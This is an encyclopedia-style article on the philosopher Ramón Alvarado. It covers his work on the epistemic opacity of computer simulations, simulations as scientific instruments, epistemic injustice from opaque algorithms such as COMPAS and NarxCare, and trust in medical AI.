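# Ramón Alvarado, philosopher of computing and data ethics

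## Training in Texas and Kansas and the work on computer simulations, 2011–2023

Ramón Alvarado is a philosopher at the University of Oregon who works on computing and on data ethics, the study of moral problems in collecting, analysing and acting on data. Philosophers of computing ask what computation is, what sort of thing a program or a simulation is, and what people can learn by using one. Alvarado's early work is mostly about knowledge. For example, if a climate simulation predicts that the sea will rise by half a metre, nobody could check the enormous number of small calculations behind that figure. Alvarado asks what would give a scientist good reason to accept it. Philosophers call such a reason an epistemic warrant, where "epistemic" means related to knowledge.

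Alvarado earned a BA in philosophy at the University of Texas at El Paso in 2011 and an MA there, with a focus on ethics, in 2014. At the University of Kansas he earned a second MA, in the epistemology of science, in 2017 and a PhD in 2020. Stone (2022) reports in *Ramón Alvarado*, a profile for the University of Oregon's magazine, that he became interested in computers through complexity science in graduate school. He noticed that breakthroughs in several fields had become possible only through programming.

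John Symons supervised Alvarado's doctorate. According to Symons's CV, he taught at El Paso from 2002, chaired the philosophy department there from 2008, and moved to Kansas in 2012. Their earliest joint work on Alvarado's CV is a translation of an essay by the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, which appeared in a 2004 volume, before any of Alvarado's degrees. The two also wrote papers together in 2016, 2019 and 2022.

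Symons also chaired the dissertation committee. Its other members were Armin Schulz, Corey Maley, the Kansas computer scientist Perry Alexander, and Paul Humphreys, the philosopher whose account of opacity Alvarado drew on in everything he wrote in these years. Alvarado defended the dissertation on 14 February 2020, some months after he started teaching at Oregon. In 2018 and 2019 he also held a research post in the Kansas branch of Science of Security, a programme that the National Security Agency funds. Alexander and Symons led the group, which studied philosophical questions about resilience, roughly a system's capacity to keep working through faults and attacks.

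### Opacity and undetected error

Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on the justification of its result. The definition mentions a person and a time because opacity can change, as when a new member of a laboratory gradually learns how a program works. Humphreys distinguished this opacity in practice from essential opacity, where the person's nature makes it impossible to know every relevant element. He thought computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans because nobody can examine and justify each step of such a long computation.

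In *Can we trust Big Data?* (2016), Symons and Alvarado applied this idea to the commercial and political use of large data sets. They argued that the distinctive trouble with Big Data is its dependence on software. Some enthusiasts had claimed that data made theory unnecessary, and scholars in Critical Data Studies had replied that people choose, collect and interpret data, and so bring their biases along. Symons and Alvarado agreed with the scholars but found their reply too general, because it holds for every kind of inquiry.

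Some of that trouble is familiar to any programmer. Large systems contain legacy code, old code that still works although no current engineer understands how. Engineers often work around it because a flight-control system, for example, cannot stop running while someone rewrites it. But the paper's main argument is about error, and builds on Symons's earlier work with Jack Horner.

Symons and Alvarado consider a small program of 1,000 lines, with one "if … then … else" branch in every ten lines. Each of the 100 branches gives the program two ways to proceed, so if the branches are independent, there are 2^100 possible paths, about 1.3 × 10^30. Testing a billion paths a second would take some 40 trillion years, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Scientific programs commonly have hundreds of thousands of lines.

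Scientists usually test a sample. A factory, for example, can test a few hundred bolts and infer how many in the batch are faulty. Symons and Alvarado argue that this inference requires errors to be distributed somewhat randomly, which cannot be taken for granted in software. One mistake can affect only the paths a program takes for a leap year or a negative number, while a million other runs go perfectly. They argue that a random distribution must either be assumed or be established by exhaustive testing, and there are too many paths to test them all.

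This argument is too quick, because a tester can supply the randomness by drawing the test cases at random. The results then put an upper limit on the likely failure rate, whatever pattern the errors have. For example, 3,000 random runs without a failure give about 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in a thousand fails. But the limit holds only for the mix of cases from which the tester drew, and the tester must know the right answer in each case. That is easy enough for a payroll program but not for a simulation of the inside of the Sun, so the argument keeps much of its force for simulations of that kind.

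Symons and Alvarado also answer the suggestion that engineers could split a program into modules and test each one separately. If the 100 branches are divided evenly among ten modules, each module has 2^10, or 1,024, paths, so 10,240 tests cover all ten and can be run in an afternoon. Symons and Alvarado object that modules interact, which opens paths that no test of a single module reaches. Together the ten modules still have 2^100 paths. How serious this is depends on how much the modules pass to one another. If each passes on only a single number within known limits, an engineer may learn nearly everything from the separate tests. Newman, in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, blames modellers who fail to adopt sound software engineering, and denies that opacity is inherent in simulation. Symons and Alvarado could accept much of this for programs written from scratch,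 but they doubt that anyone can impose such order on the large systems science already relies on, which were built up piecemeal.

Symons and Alvarado use the example of Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels from search queries faster than clinics could report them. It missed the 2009 A/H1N1 pandemic. Google changed the algorithm, and the service then overestimated flu 100 times out of 108 around the 2011–2012 season. Researchers disagreed about the cause. Some pointed to seasonal differences in search terms, others to differences in age and region, and others to Google's constant changes to its search engine, which altered the queries the flu model used. Symons and Alvarado take this disagreement as typical of large software systems, where people can measure an error and still not find its source. The case supports them only in part, because none of the proposed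 explanations is a coding mistake on an untested path, and a program without bugs might have made the same bad predictions.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, criticizes Humphreys's definition by asking what counts as an "epistemically relevant element". If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole model at each simulated date, a scientist can learn them all from the output, and the simulation is not opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, it is doubtful that each is relevant, since scientists use many instruments without knowing every detail of how they work. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

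Earlier accounts traced epistemic opacity to a person's lack of technical skill, failure to follow best practice or, for Humphreys, lack of the right sort of nature. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), Alvarado argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person looking and does not change when those limits do, so it has some other explanation. He calls such opacity agent-neutral or agent-independent.

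Better training or a thousand more testers would not reduce the program's 2^100 paths. But a being with unlimited time could follow every path, and the program would be transparent to it. So one can say that path complexity does reflect a limit of the agent, namely being finite. To block this reply, Alvarado needs cases in which more time and speed would not help either. It is not obvious that the length of a computation alone ever provides such a case.

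The similar-sounding term "representational opacity" comes from *Big data thick mediation and representational opacity*, a 2017 essay on the economic and cultural effects of Big Data. Rafael Alvarado of the University of Virginia, not Ramón Alvarado, wrote it with Humphreys.

### When to believe a simulation

In "Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation" (2019), Symons and Alvarado consider whether scientists should rely on simulations that are opaque. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, they base trust in simulations on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theoretical principles, and warn that without these simulation "risks becoming little more than speculation". They call their position conservative and defend it against two prominent accounts.

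"Entitlement" is the philosopher Tyler Burge's term for a right to believe something without first gathering evidence for it, as long as there is no reason to doubt it. Alvarado (2020) explains it with a traffic light in the dissertation *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*. A driver with a green light may believe that the car on the crossing road will stop, despite knowing nothing about that car, its brakes or its driver. The entitlement lapses if the other car is swerving.

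Alvarado's dissertation rejects two arguments that scientists are entitled to believe a simulation without separate justification. The first treats a simulation as a transparent conveyer, which passes content along without adding anything that needs its own justification, much as memory carries an earlier line of a proof forward to the next. The second compares a simulation to an expert, whose word a layperson may reasonably take. Alvarado denies that simulations are either transparent conveyers or sources of expert testimony. He also argues that science has never accepted instruments on entitlement alone. People have to rely on entitlements in everyday life, but scientific inquiry requires a higher standard.

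The dissertation also rejects a purely pragmatic defence of simulations. Alvarado compares it to worshippers justifying, as best they can, their reliance on a mechanical oracle they do not understand, and argues that scientists need a different kind of reason for accepting a simulation. He requires sound theory behind the design, properly curated data, and empirical evidence for the results, and he accepts that much of the present use of simulations may therefore be hard to justify. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) offers a more permissive answer, computational reliabilism, on which a reliable process can justify belief in its results even if the process is opaque.

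*Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (Alvarado, 2021), an article Alvarado drew from the dissertation, gives the fullest explanation of why a program does not simply inherit the warrant of the good theory it implements. Theories in physics typically use continuous equations. Programmers replace these with discrete approximations that a machine can step through, turn the approximations into code, and run the code on particular hardware. At each stage someone makes choices that the theory does not dictate, and some of them are improvised engineering. A scientific model is also meant to represent a phenomenon in the world, whereas the numerical scheme is meant only to produce values close to the model's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* notes that the machine does not, strictly speaking, solve the original equations.

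A textbook example shows the gap. The equation dy/dt = −ky describes steady decay, and its solution shrinks smoothly towards zero. A program can approximate the solution in steps of length Δt by repeatedly multiplying y by (1 − kΔt). With k = 1 and Δt = 0.1, the factor is 0.9, and the numbers follow the true curve fairly well. With Δt = 3, the factor is −2, and a program that starts from 1 prints −2, 4, −8. This output is nonsense even though the theory of decay is as well confirmed as before and the code has no bugs. No amount of evidence for the theory would have revealed the problem.

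So the warrant has to come at least partly from tests of the program itself. Alvarado draws a comparison with a telescope. Someone can trust the whole of optics and still have no reason yet to trust a particular telescope. The comparison is fair, but it reveals a problem for the conservative view. Astronomers can point a new telescope at a ship or a tower and then check the view up close. People value simulations most where no such check is available, and Symons and Alvarado give the interior of the Sun as an example. If "empirical evidence for the results" means direct comparison with the target, the standard rules out some of the most useful simulations in science. If indirect evidence is enough, such as spectral analysis of the Sun's light, the standard is reasonable, but someone has to say how much evidence it requires.

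### Simulations as instruments

Alvarado's dissertation, the article and his 2023 book *Simulating Science* all defend what he calls the instrument view, which holds that computer simulations are scientific instruments, or at least candidates for that status. He places them in the same broad class as telescopes and stethoscopes.

He argues against two traditions. Because early computers solved equations that people could not solve by hand, many philosophers treated simulations as an extension of mathematics or as a special kind of model. Others concluded that simulating is a form of experiment, because much in a simulation does not come from theory and scientists often learn something new by running one. Many writers compromised by placing simulation somewhere between theory and experiment.

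Against the first tradition, Alvarado insists that describing a process is different from carrying it out, just as a recipe is different from both the baking and the cake. A person or a machine has to perform the operations that solve an equation. Similarly, a model specifies how a system changes, and the simulation runs through those changes. For the same reason, a picture of a future galaxy is not a simulation, even if a simulation produced it. The numerical gap described above also supports his view, since the mathematics inside the program is no longer the mathematics of the theory.

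The case against the second tradition is similar. A scientist can write down a complete experimental procedure, including controls and data handling, and have a computer simulate it, which the experiment itself does not do. A simulation can also be used in an experiment without being the experiment, just as a laboratory can.

By elimination, Alvarado classifies computer simulations as instruments. He defines an instrument broadly, as a technical artifact, meaning a physically realised object or process that someone designed as a means to an end. To count as a scientific instrument, it must also survive rigorous testing, and the article leaves open which simulations do. The view offers an explanation for why simulations seem to fall between theory and experiment, since other instruments do too. A stethoscope's design draws on theory, and a doctor can use it to test a hypothesis, but nobody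 thinks that it is a theory or an experiment, or that medicine needed a new branch of method to accommodate it. Alvarado follows the philosopher Davis Baird, who argued that instruments are a source of scientific knowledge in their own right and that philosophers had neglected them.

Alvarado calls simulations hybrid instruments because they fit more than one category of instrument. Humphreys had distinguished three ways in which a device can extend human knowledge. Extrapolation stretches an ability people already have, as a microscope stretches sight. Conversion changes information from one form into another. Augmentation gives access to features of the world that people cannot naturally detect. Simulations extrapolate by speeding up calculation enormously, and they convert by turning columns of numbers into moving images. Humphreys doubted that computers had achieved augmentation in mathematics,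 but Alvarado thinks this doubt is misplaced. In Baird's classification, a simulation is partly a model and partly a measuring device. The book devotes a chapter to the idea of hybrid instruments and draws on the history of science and the philosophy of technology to show that instruments have always had this intermediate place.

Alvarado's dissertation discusses at length an objection from a group of philosophers around the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, who hold that simulation is too varied to be a tool. They argue that building a simulation takes many stages, many kinds of expertise and several communities that barely share a language, so simulation looks more like a whole practice, such as engineering or medicine. Alvarado replies that the telescope was just as varied. Galileo's instrument also required different crafts and a long struggle for acceptance, and it upset more than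 one field. If variety disqualified simulations as instruments, it would also disqualify the telescope, which nobody would accept. This reply rebuts the objection but does not show that simulations are instruments. Alvarado acknowledges this and says he uses the historical cases to defend his view, not to prove it.

The arguments from difference show only that a simulation is not identical with the model it runs or the experiment it imitates, and few of Alvarado's opponents claimed that it was. They said that simulating is a special *kind* of modelling or experimenting, and someone could hold that running a program is an experiment on a model while the computer and its code are the instrument. Alvarado's own wording sometimes allows this reading, because he describes a simulation both as a performance and as the thing that performs. His best answer is that he offers the instrument view as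 the best explanation of the facts, and it accounts for the in-between status of simulations with a single assumption.

A more serious objection to calling simulations instruments rests on the philosopher Rom Harré's definition of an instrument as something that registers an effect of some state of the material environment. A thermometer qualifies because heat moves its mercury, but a weather simulation can run without anything in the atmosphere acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that programmers often design a simulation's display to look like an instrument's output, which makes the simulation appear to measure air pressure or ocean currents. In a footnote, Alvarado concedes that simulations fail Harré's test on a narrow reading, since they are not sensors, but suggests that on a broader reading they may not differ much from a digital thermometer, which also depends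 on software.

But a digital thermometer has a sensor, and its software only processes what the sensor picks up. Without the sensor, the number on the display would not be a temperature reading. Some simulations have a counterpart to the sensor, such as weather models that take in new observations, and the comparison fits them fairly well. It does not fit a simulation of a star's interior, or of a world with a made-up law of gravity. Alvarado can still call these simulations instruments, because his generous definition requires no contact with the thing under study, but the word then no longer implies the main reason people trust a thermometer. In the book's chapter on implications, he addresses this problem and finds it difficult to say which warrants would justify relying on simulations as scientific instruments.

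## Data ethics at the University of Oregon, from 2019

Alvarado became an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Oregon in 2019, after teaching Business Ethics at Kansas from 2015 to 2018. His CV lists five courses for his first year at Oregon. In the autumn he taught Ethics of Technology, subtitled "Autonomous Technology", and Moral Theory, subtitled "From metaethics to meaning in a good life". In the winter he taught Internet, Society and Philosophy, as well as Data Ethics, a course he had designed himself to introduce the subject to students whose majors rely heavily on data science. In the spring he taught Critical Reasoning.

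Alvarado also joined the university's interdisciplinary Presidential Initiative in Data Science, and for a time he was the philosophy department's data ethics coordinator. According to Stone, he lectured on computational ethics to undergraduates in mathematics, statistics and machine learning. In 2019 he worked in a research group that looked for data ethics projects and grants that the university could share with Oregon Health & Science University, a medical university in Portland.

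Alvarado told Stone that he finds metadata, or data about other data files, particularly worrying. A photograph posted online, for example, may include a record of where the user took it. Alvarado thinks this record is far more useful than the picture for drawing conclusions about the user. People usually create such records without choosing to, and he asks what basis they would have for claiming to own them.

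Alvarado was most likely promoted to associate professor in 2025, although some university pages still give his old rank. The University of Oregon's *Philosophy* page listed him as an assistant professor in November 2024 and as an associate professor by December 2025. Hunt (2025) reports in *96 UO faculty members receive promotion in 2025* that the university gave 29 people tenure and promotion to associate professor that year. Alvarado's name does not appear in the university's *2026 Faculty Promotions* (2026).

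### Wronging people as knowers

In 2019 Alvarado gave talks in Kansas, Bergamo and Stuttgart on a harm that he thought data ethics had neglected. Symons and Alvarado (2022) argued in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, published in *Synthese*, that automated systems can wrong people as knowers, interpreters and sources of testimony. They ask what these systems do to a person's epistemic standing, meaning other people's judgments of what that person is able to know. Data ethicists had mostly asked whether data sets were biased, whether companies misused their systems, where errors arose, and who gained power. Symons and Alvarado assume that human dignity depends significantly on the capacity to understand, reason and interpret.

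The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" and distinguished two kinds. Testimonial injustice happens when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity. One example is a doctor who discounts a woman's report of pain, assuming that women exaggerate.

Hermeneutical injustice occurs when unjust social conditions keep people from understanding or describing what has happened to them. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before it had a name. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl retell how Carmita Wood could not make sense of her own experience until she spoke to Lin Farley at Cornell. Farley and her seminar students had compared their experiences of unwanted advances, and their discussions eventually produced the term "sexual harassment".

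Symons and Alvarado follow Fricker in treating epistemic injustice as a form of discrimination, though some philosophers use the term for an unfair distribution of schooling or information. Such discrimination can occur even when the victim gets more than a fair share of other goods. Their example is the sitcom *Everybody Hates Chris*, in which Chris is a black pupil at a mostly white school. His teacher gives him extra help because she wrongly assumes that he is less capable than his classmates. She also applies on his behalf for a scholarship for children of single parents who rent their homes, and replies "Sure you do" when he tells her that he lives with both parents and that they own their house.

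Chris gains attention and perhaps money, but the teacher still wrongs him by refusing to believe what he says about his own family. Symons and Alvarado accept that someone in his place might decide the benefits were worth the harm, but nobody can sensibly decide that without first recognising the harm. This is a good argument for naming the harm. It leaves open how much the harm should count, which a hospital would need to know if it had to choose between a more accurate test and a more respectful one.

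On their account, a person suffers an epistemic harm when others, intentionally or not, wrongly lower that person's standing as a knower or witness. The harm is not always unjust, but it is an injustice if it happens because the person is in a marginal or subordinate position.

### The parole case

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, had an excellent record of rehabilitation, but the parole board denied him parole, citing a risk score from COMPAS. Authorities in many parts of the United States use this commercial program to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. It uses survey answers from both the prisoner and an evaluator. The company that owns it treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret.

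Rodríguez compared his answers and score with those of other inmates and concluded that a single question had probably raised his score. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison authorities to ask for a new assessment, but the score did not change. The courts offered little help, because a defendant who wants to see privileged evidence often has to convince a judge that it could be necessary to the case, which is hard to do without having seen it.

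Symons and Alvarado classify this as hermeneutical injustice, because the secrecy unfairly prevented Rodríguez from understanding what had happened to him. The authorities also trusted the score over the supervisor, which harmed the supervisor's standing as a witness. The lawyer and the parole board could not inspect the program either, so in a sense it diminished everyone involved. But Symons and Alvarado say only Rodríguez suffered an injustice, because the others took part voluntarily and the decision was not about them.

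The better-known charge against COMPAS is that it is racially biased. Journalists had found that its errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, and other researchers then disputed the journalists' method. Symons and Alvarado set that charge aside and focus on how much statistical expertise the dispute required, because a prisoner is very unlikely to have it.

It is less clear that the case fits Fricker's second category. Carmita Wood lacked a concept, whereas Rodríguez knew what an unfair score was and lacked only the facts about how the company had calculated his. Symons and Alvarado include his case by counting "criteria" among the things a victim may be unable to access. This broadens the idea considerably, since on a loose reading any confidential file would qualify. They can limit it by requiring that the secrecy hide a wrong from someone in a subordinate position, a requirement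 that Rodríguez's case meets.

Milano and Prunkl put more weight on isolation than on opacity. They point out that personalised systems show each user something different, so people never find out how their treatment compares with anyone else's. Someone who sees advertisements only for badly paid jobs, for instance, may not know that others see better ones. The parole case supports their view. Although the program remained as opaque as ever, Rodríguez made progress by comparing notes with people in the same situation, roughly as Farley's students had done.

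### The dean and the department head

The workplace example is imaginary, but universities do buy software that ranks academics by publications, citations, prizes and grants. In the example, an art historian has an offer from another university, and the dean has to decide whether to pay more to keep her. According to the software, her departure would not affect the university's reputation. The head of her department insists that it would be a serious loss, but the dean accepts the software's assessment.

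Symons and Alvarado say that if the software were the better judge, the department head should defer to it and would suffer no epistemic harm. In their story, however, it is not the better judge. The art historian has written four essays for edited volumes or exhibition catalogues, which her field values but commercial indexes often miss. Her three most cited articles are four years old, and some disciplines would no longer count them. If the dean had relied on an outside consultant with a checklist and no knowledge of art history, everyone would see the mistake, and the department head could challenge the checklist. The company's secrecy prevents that here. Symons and Alvarado call the result a relatively mild testimonial injustice.

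In this example, Symons and Alvarado extend Fricker's idea to well-paid professionals, who can suffer the injustice because of their place in a hierarchy. But Fricker's listener is prejudiced, while the dean may simply have believed a salesman and misjudged which source was more accurate, a mistake people also make about their superiors. To call it an injustice, one has to show that the dean discounted the department head's judgment partly because of the head's lower rank. Symons and Alvarado have some evidence for this, because they report that vendors market the software by contrasting its data with the supposedly unreliable intuitions of department heads and other subordinates.

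Their two verdicts are also hard to reconcile. Rodríguez's supervisor knew him and, like the department head, gave an informed opinion that was passed over in favor of a program's output. Yet they describe the supervisor as harmed and the department head as unjustly treated. If rank is what matters, both should count as unjustly treated.

According to the University of Oregon's news article about the paper, *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, Alvarado makes a bolder claim, that harm can occur even when an algorithm outperforms a human and nothing goes wrong. This seems to conflict with the paper's concession about the department head. The two claims are consistent only if they concern different harms. An accurate program does not wrong an expert whose judgment is worse, but it can still leave people unable to find out why a decision went against them. Alvarado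 told the university that such systems also harm the decision-makers, "by lowering their status as knowers".

### Whether software can be unjust

Symons and Alvarado hold that software, though not itself a wrongdoer, adds something of its own to an injustice, chiefly by being opaque and by leaving people no way to get a mistake corrected. Programmers sometimes answer critics by saying that software is only mathematics, and that any injustice comes from the data or from the people who use it. Symons and Alvarado think this is partly right, since the same algorithm can be harmless in astronomy and harmful in a courtroom. But they compare it to a loaded gun that someone brings into a bar fight. The gun did not start the fight, but it changes the amount and kind of damage done, in a way that a knife would not.

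To make this more precise, Symons and Alvarado borrow a scheme from the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, who sorts moral problems by whether a technology is necessary for them and whether it is sufficient. The internet is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem of pornography. Computers are necessary for hacking but not sufficient, since they can exist without it. The internet was sufficient to raise the question of who should have access, but not necessary, since libraries had raised it before. A problem is specific to a technology if the technology is both necessary and sufficient for it. Symons and Alvarado tentatively place the epistemic injustices of data science in this last group.

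That claim is too strong, as their own examples show. They say that using an opaque system to sort handwritten addresses is unproblematic, so opacity is not sufficient. Chris's teacher disbelieved him without using a computer, so software is not necessary for testimonial injustice in general. One could defend the claim of necessity by describing the wrong more narrowly, as losing out to an automated score nobody can inspect, since that wrong requires an automated score. The score would still not be sufficient, because it does no harm until someone with authority relies on it.

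Symons and Alvarado write that some of these systems are opaque in a way "that no amount of education can overcome". That may be true of a large neural network. But they say in a footnote that the injustice to Rodríguez in the parole case stemmed from trade secrecy, which the company could have ended by publishing the weights.

Giorgia Pozzi, a philosopher at Delft, develops their approach in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2024). She examines NarxCare, a commercial system that scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. The score depends partly on how far a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, how many specialists the patient has seen, and any history of sexual abuse. A person who lives in the countryside and has a complicated illness can therefore look like an addict shopping around for pills.

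Pozzi describes Kathryn, a woman with severe pain from endometriosis. Because her score was high, a hospital sent her home without explanation and her gynaecologist stopped treating her. She eventually worked out that the strong medicines she needed for her sick pets had probably raised it, but she could not get her record cleared.

Pozzi finds both of Fricker's kinds of injustice here. Doctors use the score to decide whether a patient is trustworthy, so they are less likely to believe a patient with a high score. The score also changes what being at risk of addiction means in practice. The system counts as a success if doctors write fewer prescriptions, whether or not the patients who lose their medicine were misusing it. This case fits hermeneutical injustice better than the parole case does, because the system interferes with a concept that patients need to describe themselves.

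Pozzi stays neutral about whether software is an agent that can act unjustly, and calls the injustice structural. Institutions can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to do so. A doctor may want to believe a patient with a high score, but prescribing to such patients risks a reputation for overprescribing and even the loss of the doctor's licence. Fricker herself thought that hermeneutical injustice has no perpetrator, so for that kind, at least, there is no need to find a culprit, human or otherwise.

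Two commentators objected to Pozzi's argument about testimonial injustice. Gillett argued that ordinary medicine is full of the same injustice, and Nguyen argued that the real problem is automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much. Pozzi agreed with Gillett about ordinary medicine but replied that a faulty scoring system repeats its errors across far more patients and leaves them fewer ways to object. When a single doctor is prejudiced, colleagues can at least notice and overrule the decision. Pozzi replied to Nguyen that training doctors to be more sceptical would not be enough, because legal pressure would make it extremely hard for even a doctor who distrusts the score to go against it.

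The second reply points to something Kathryn and Rodríguez have in common. Each found a plausible explanation for the score, but nobody with the power to change the score acted on it. More transparent software would have helped them find the explanation more easily, but they also needed an appeal process. Symons and Alvarado mention the lack of recourse alongside opacity, though they present it largely as a feature of the technology. In these two cases it looks more like a choice by the institutions, which could have let a person overrule the score.

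Later writers have mostly taken up the link between opacity and recourse. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) credits Symons and Alvarado with the point that an opaque algorithm can hide discrimination and frustrate attempts to challenge it. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) places their paper in a growing field of "algorithmic epistemic injustice" and notes that this earlier work dealt mainly with systems that classify people or make decisions about them, not programs that generate text. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) returns to decision systems and links many epistemic injustices, including Fricker's two, to particular algorithmic mechanisms.

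## Trust in opaque AI and AI as an epistemic technology, 2021–2026

Risk scores like those from COMPAS are easy to distrust because experts dispute their accuracy. Medical imaging is a harder case for a critic of opaque software, since AI programs have often matched specialists there. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "we should stop training radiologists now". According to Wachter's *Premature Autopsy*, Hinton thought it obvious that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, would outperform radiologists within five years.

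### Pigeons and radiologists

Alvarado opposes this view in *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?* (2022), an article in *Bioethics* that compares the software with pigeons. The comparison rests on an experiment, published in 2015, in which Richard Levenson and colleagues showed eight pigeons magnified slides of human breast tissue on a touchscreen. A bird pecked one coloured button for benign tissue and another for malignant, and got food when it was right. The birds' accuracy rose from 50 percent, which is chance, to about 85 percent in roughly two weeks. They did almost as well on slides they had never seen. When the researchers pooled the answers of four birds, accuracy reached 99 percent.

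The pigeons also learned to spot tiny calcium deposits on mammograms. But they could not learn to tell which suspicious masses were malignant. They memorised the training images and failed on new ones.

Presumably no hospital would replace its specialists with a flock of pigeons, even if the flock were 99 percent accurate. If accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital would have no good reason to refuse. One difference is that pigeons can't give reasons, whereas a radiologist can tell a surgeon which shadow led to the diagnosis, or say that an image is too blurred to judge.

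Two equally accurate readers can also make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each reads 95 out of 100 scans correctly, but one misses only faint tumours while the other's misses follow no pattern that anyone can find. The hospital knows which scans need a second look only when the first reader has read them.

Still, some of the reluctance to rely on pigeons probably comes from their limited track record. If a flock had performed this well for years, in many hospitals and on every kind of scan, refusing its help would be harder to defend. The example is therefore a stronger argument against replacing doctors because of a test score than against ever replacing them.

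Alex John London has argued that medicine already accepts much that it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Alvarado answers in a note to *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (2023) that the standard of explanation depends on who is talking to whom. A patient may accept a treatment that the doctor cannot fully explain, but a doctor who consults a radiologist as a fellow expert expects more. He adds that defenders of opaque systems often assume an emergency in which the technology could save lives, and that most people are not in an emergency most of the time.

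This answer shows that experts owe each other reasons, but those reasons need not describe a mechanism. One doctor can recommend lithium to another by citing clinical trials. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a breast screening trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial tested AI as support for radiologists, not as a replacement, so it gives a strong reason to use the software that way but no direct evidence for Hinton's advice.

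Radiologists have so far done well in the period when Hinton expected AI to overtake them. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that radiology was the second-highest-paid medical specialty in the United States in 2025, with an average income of $520,000. Its explanation, which overlaps only partly with Alvarado's, is that models did worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, regulators and insurers hesitated over fully autonomous systems, and radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis.

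PhilPeople lists three short commentaries on medical AI in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. The 2021 commentary is about error and reliability in programs that make diagnoses from social media, and the 2024 one is about machine learning and human reasoning in clinical decisions. The title of the 2023 commentary describes ChatGPT as a challenge to the "reason-giving" aspect of healthcare. Chatbots complicate the comparison with pigeons because they supply fluent reasons on request. A doctor has to ask whether those reasons are good and whether they played any part in producing the answer.

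### Trust without goodwill

Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. Someone who relies on a shelf to hold books is annoyed if it collapses, but a friend who breaks a promise betrays their trust. On many accounts, the difference is that trusting a person involves counting on their goodwill.

In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (2023), Alvarado argues that if people are to trust AI at all, they should give it only epistemic trust, which is trust in something as a source of knowledge. A patient usually trusts a doctor both to know which drug works and to care whether the patient recovers. Only the first kind of trust could make sense for a diagnostic program. Alvarado does not claim that AI deserves epistemic trust, and a note in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* clarifies that whether anyone can epistemically trust AI is still an open question.

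One question is what epistemic trust adds to reliance. People rely on thermometers for information, but few would say they trust thermometers in any richer sense. If epistemic trust is only the expectation that an output is probably correct, Alvarado's question is about evidence of accuracy. If it also involves accepting the program's output without checking, as a layperson accepts an expert's word, it needs a stronger justification, and Alvarado had already denied in his dissertation that simulations are sources of expert testimony.

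Other philosophers extend trust in AI beyond matters of knowledge. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes Philip Nickel's proposal that trusting a medical AI means giving it discretion to answer important questions, including questions about treatment. Choosing between a drug that prolongs life and one that leaves the patient more comfortable depends partly on what the patient values, so a program could predict both outcomes perfectly and still not settle the choice.

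### What makes a technology epistemic

Alvarado's restriction of trust in AI to epistemic trust depends on a claim about what AI is for. In the 2022 preprint of *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, Alvarado defined epistemic technologies as those "exclusively and intrinsically designed to enhance our capacities as knowers". The published article makes the more cautious claim that AI is *primarily* designed, developed and deployed for epistemic contexts such as inquiry, to manipulate epistemic content such as data, through epistemic operations such as prediction and analysis.

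All three criteria are needed because almost anything can help somebody find something out. A geologist can crack open a rock with a hammer, and coffee helps laboratory staff keep working, so under a loose enough definition both the hammer and the coffee maker would count as technologies of inquiry. Alvarado compares a hammer with an abacus to show that use alone does not determine whether something is an epistemic technology. Someone could build an abacus out of hammers, but a hammer as it stands cannot do an abacus's job, so the two must differ in more than how people use them.

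He also distinguishes an artifact's purpose from how it works and the setting it serves. A carburettor's purpose is to mix fuel with air. It does this with valves, and the mixture lets an engine run.

Alvarado holds that epistemic tasks require cognitive processes, but that not every cognitive process is an epistemic task. Some philosophers would call photosynthesis cognitive, because a plant processes information as it responds to its surroundings, but saying that the plant thereby gains knowledge would be a large further step. Alvarado ties the term "epistemic" to practices of creating and acquiring knowledge, and does not require an epistemic technology to have beliefs.

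A technology does not have to succeed at its task to be epistemic. A broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew because its design explains what it is. Likewise, a program built to predict disease is an epistemic technology even if its predictions are worthless. The preprint's phrase about enhancing people's capacities left this less clear. Alvarado notes a complication from Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who hold that software cannot malfunction as a hammer can, since a word processor that fails to process words is not a word processor. The corkscrew comparison fits a classifier that runs but gives wrong answers better than one that does not run.

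A program that sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant easily meets Alvarado's criteria for an epistemic technology, because doctors use it to find something out, it works on data, and it produces a prediction. Alvarado points out that such programs strictly process statistical patterns in the numbers that encode pixels, rather than images. He considers this a source of their opacity, but the numbers still count as data.

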